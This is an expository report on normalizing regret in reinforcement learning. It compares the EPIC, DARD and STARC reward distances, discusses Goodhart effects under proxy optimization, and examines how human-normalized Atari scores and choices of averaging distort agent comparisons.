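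An older measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), fails this test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced it with an upper bound on regret that depends on the overall size of the true reward, roughly the square root of the sum of its squared values. The tenant's rent makes this size very large without giving the agent anything more to lose.

EPIC first removes some differences between two rewards that can't affect which policy is best, then measures how closely the adjusted rewards correlate across steps from one state to another. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. By design, EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it also counts steps that can never happen.

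Suppose the true reward and the proxy both give a million points for an impossible event, the shelves filling up without a delivery, and disagree about everything else. The million points dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero. But the policy that the proxy favors could be the worst one for the grocer. EPIC's limit on regret still holds, but it is useless here because it multiplies the tiny distance by the enormous size of the rewards, which gives a number large enough to allow the worst possible loss.

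EPIC also sometimes assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) improves on EPIC by accounting for how the environment moves between states. Skalse and colleagues point out that impossible transitions can still affect DARD and nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) measures remove every difference between rewards that can't change how they rank policies. The STARC paper proves that all these measures are sound. It also proves a bound in the other direction, so rewards that are far apart can always lead to a large loss relative to the range.

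An experiment compared EPIC, DARD and a STARC measure on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The STARC measure scaled and compared rewards in the same way as the other two. Its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Squaring the correlations shows that the STARC distance accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in regret and the EPIC distance for about 61 percent.

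The correlations also depended on how rewards were scaled and compared. A different method raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor one lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes STARC's advantage as marginal and says STARC takes much more computing because it requires estimating a policy's value first. Estimates can also be far off in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with an equivalent one, which should be at distance 0. They estimated the distance at about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates did rank the rewards correctly.

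A good result in small random environments may not carry over to harder tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares a series of redesigned rewards with a reference reward for simulated robots. The correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark performance was close to zero in both sets of tasks (−0.08 and 0.08). One possible reason is that benchmark performance also depends on how easily an agent learns from a reward. Skalse and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating regret for policies that were already optimal.

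### Comparing losses across environments

A common scale also lets researchers compare how much true value agents lose in very different environments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) sets the value of the worst policy to 0 and that of the best to 1. On this scale, an agent's value is 1 minus its proportional regret.

The researchers tested whether optimizing a proxy more strongly first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Their environments included grids, cliffs, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one, they drew a true reward at random and created proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength, producing 30,400 data points. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments.

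Suppose the grocer's agent is trained on takings, and its true value climbs to 80 before falling to 60. If the worst policy is worth −100 and the best is worth 100, the agent's value on the common scale falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Karwowski and colleagues call the size of this fall the normalized drop height.

The figure of 19.3 percent doesn't depend on the scale, because a fall in value is still a fall when the units change. The scale matters only for comparing the sizes of the falls. Since the rewards were random, we can't use the figure to estimate how often training on a proxy goes wrong in practice.

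### Random play or the worst policy?

The choice of floor can decide which agent looks better. Suppose the grocer tests agents P and Q on two tasks. Task 1 is ordering stock, where random orders do as badly as the worst policy. Task 2 is setting the fridge temperature every hour. Random settings average out to a tolerable temperature, while the worst policy keeps the fridges warm and spoils everything.

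| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 1,000 | 100 |
| Random play | 0 | 90 |
| Worst policy | 0 | −900 |
| Agent P | 900 | 91 |
| Agent Q | 850 | 99 |

These are their regrets against the optimum:

| Measure | P on each task | Q on each task | P overall | Q overall | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regret (total) | 100 and 9 | 150 and 1 | 109 | 151 | P |
| Random floor (mean) | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.15 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Q |
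| Worst-policy floor (mean) | 0.1 and 0.009 | 0.15 and 0.001 | 0.0545 | 0.0755 | P |

P is 50 points ahead on ordering, and Q is 8 points ahead on the fridges. With random play as the floor, the range is 1,000 for ordering and 10 for the fridges, so a point on the fridges counts 100 times as much as a point on ordering. With the worst policy as the floor, both ranges are 1,000, so the points count equally. Q is ahead overall whenever a point on the fridges counts more than 6.25 times as much as a point on ordering, which happens when the floor for the fridges is above −60.

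If a point is worth the same on both tasks, say one dollar, the grocer doesn't need to normalize. P loses $42 less than Q, so the grocer should choose P. Normalizing makes sense when the units can't be compared, or when the grocer wants to know something other than the total loss.

Random play is a good floor for testing whether an agent has learned anything. P earns 91 for the fridges, but random settings earn 90, so P's score is weak evidence of learning. Random play is also easy to measure, since a researcher only has to run it.

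The floor set by a random policy depends on which actions the designers list. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) includes a test in which an agent walks through three connected corridors to a reward. The basic version has 5 actions, and two others add actions that do nothing, for a total of 10 and 20. An agent that chooses at random wastes more steps when there are more useless actions, which can change the floor even though the best route is the same.

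Using the worst policy as the floor avoids this problem, and no agent can then score above 1. But finding the worst policy is as hard as finding the best, because it means optimizing the reward with its sign reversed. This floor can also make serious losses look negligible, because giving an agent the power to do more damage can improve its score even if its behavior stays the same. If the grocer's original agent were able to burn down the shop, which would lose a million points, its regret of 40 would give it a score of about 0.00004 instead of 0.2.

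The main weakness of the argument that a loss is large if it is most of what could be lost is that the worst policy may not be a plausible outcome. Other measures therefore use a different scale. RegretBench uses answering immediately as its floor, the definition of catastrophe uses the orthogonal value, and the measure of goal-directedness uses the agent's own ceiling as the top of its scale.

### Ranges close to zero

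If an agent does worse than the floor, a narrow range can push its score far above 1. An agent that keeps the fridges warm and earns −900 has a regret of 1,000 on that task, so with random play as the floor, it scores 100. Even if it orders stock perfectly, its average over the two tasks is 50. The high score is a useful warning about the fridges, but the average barely reflects how well the agent orders stock.

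Regret can't be divided by a range of zero. If the worst policy is the floor, a range of zero means that all policies have the same value and none has any regret, so Turner sets the score to 0. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026), a paper on learning which reports to accept, does the same. If random play is the floor, the range can be zero even though some policies do badly. For example, if random fridge settings were optimal, an agent that spoiled the food would still have regret, so a score of 0 would be wrong.

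As with agents of little ability, a narrow range also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose the researcher doesn't know exactly how well random fridge settings do, and is equally likely to estimate 85 or 95 instead of 90. The estimated range is then 15 or 5, and P's regret of 9 gives a score of 0.6 or 1.8 instead of 0.9. These scores average 1.2, which is too high even though the estimates are right on average.

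More runs of random play would make the estimate more precise. The researcher could also add up the regrets and the ranges before dividing, which gives 109/1,010 for P and 151/1,010 for Q. This avoids the tiny denominator, but it again assumes that a point is worth the same on both tasks.

### Human-normalized Atari scores

The best-known example of these problems comes from Atari video games. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented DQN, an agent that learned to play 49 of the games from the images on the screen. Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another, so they compared DQN with random play and with a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

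Human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 100 percent means the agent matches the human tester, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random play. Written as a fraction, the score is 1 minus normalized regret, with the tester as the reference and random play as the floor. The range is therefore the margin by which the tester beat random play, which can be much smaller than the margin an agent could achieve.

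In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 and the tester scored 17,298, a range of only 1,041 points. DQN scored 42,684, which exceeds random play by 2,538.6 percent of that range. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) presents a faster version of DQN that scored 129,182.8, or 10,847.8 percent. That result alone adds 221 percentage points to an average over the 49 games, while an agent that matched the tester in every game would average 100 percent.

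Noise grows in the same way. DQN's Video Pinball scores had a standard deviation of 16,287 points across its 30 test episodes, which is more than 1,500 percentage points after normalization.

The range is even narrower in Double Dunk, a basketball game. *Atari-5* (2022) reports average scores of −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human, so both lose badly. An agent that ties the game scores 863 percent. If the human had done one point worse, the same tie would score 1,613 percent. In Private Eye, the human beats random play by almost 70,000 points, so one point in Double Dunk changes the percentage as much as about 32,000 points in Private Eye.

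Sometimes the human does worse than random play. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested agents from starting points taken from a human expert's games. From these starting points in Video Pinball, random play scores 20,452 and the human scores 15,641, so the range is negative.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports −4.65 percent for one agent and 7,220.51 percent for another on the same kind of test. The human scored below random play, so dividing by the signed gap between them would give a negative score to any agent that beat random play. The paper seems to have divided by the absolute size of the gap instead. The agent with −4.65 percent scored about 224 points below random play but about 4,600 points above the human, which its percentage doesn't show.

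### Wider ranges and other averages

One remedy is to widen the range. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a tiny improvement over an earlier agent can look like hundreds of percent of human performance, so it divides the improvement by the distance from random play to the human or the earlier agent, whichever did better. If we apply this to Video Pinball, the faster version of DQN improves on the original by 327 percent instead of 8,309 percentage points. But the range now depends on the earlier agent, so results measured against different predecessors aren't comparable.

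Another remedy is to keep the scores but replace the mean with the median. The best agent in the dueling networks paper had a mean of 591.9 percent across 57 games but a median of 172.1 percent. *The Reactor* (2017) criticizes the mean for giving more weight to games that computers play well and humans play badly, and the median for ignoring progress on very hard games. Scoring 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge instead of zero leaves an agent's median unchanged, because both scores are below human level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that developers can raise the median by tuning their agent for the games with scores closest to it, even if the mean stays poor.

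*The Reactor* also ranks the agents on each game and averages the ranks, which avoids dividing by a range. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so Agent Q would get the same credit for beating P by 8 points on the fridges as for beating it by 800.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It gives the example of James Bond, a game in which two agents scored more than 50 times the human level. In an ordinary mean over 57 games, scoring 50 times the human level in one game adds almost as much as matching the human level in all of them.

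Its other recommendation is the optimality gap. Like the DreamerV2 comparison, this measure caps scores, but it caps them at the human level and then averages how far the agent falls short of that level. In this report's terms, it is normalized regret against the human, with negative regrets set to zero.

Clipping bad results is riskier. If the grocer counted every normalized regret above 1 as 1, the agent that spoils all the food would get the same score on the fridges as random settings, which earn 90.

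The interquartile mean can also hide catastrophic failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site and collected huge negative rewards. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of runs, which could remove all the failures that a misalignment researcher would want to see. The paper describes the interquartile mean as most useful for summarizing results across many environments.

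Despite these criticisms, researchers use the original human scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalizes results for 26 games with the scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. Using fixed scores makes papers easier to compare, because nobody can improve a result by choosing a weaker human. But any error in those scores affects every paper that uses them.

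*The Arcade Learning Environment* warned in 2012 that human scores are an awkward standard, because people often play without trying to maximize their score and know things about the world that a learning agent doesn't. One of its alternatives is a range set by the best and worst scores of 37 very simple agents, such as one that presses random buttons and others that always press the same button. Anyone can reproduce this range, but a score of 1 means only that an agent has matched the best of these simple agents.
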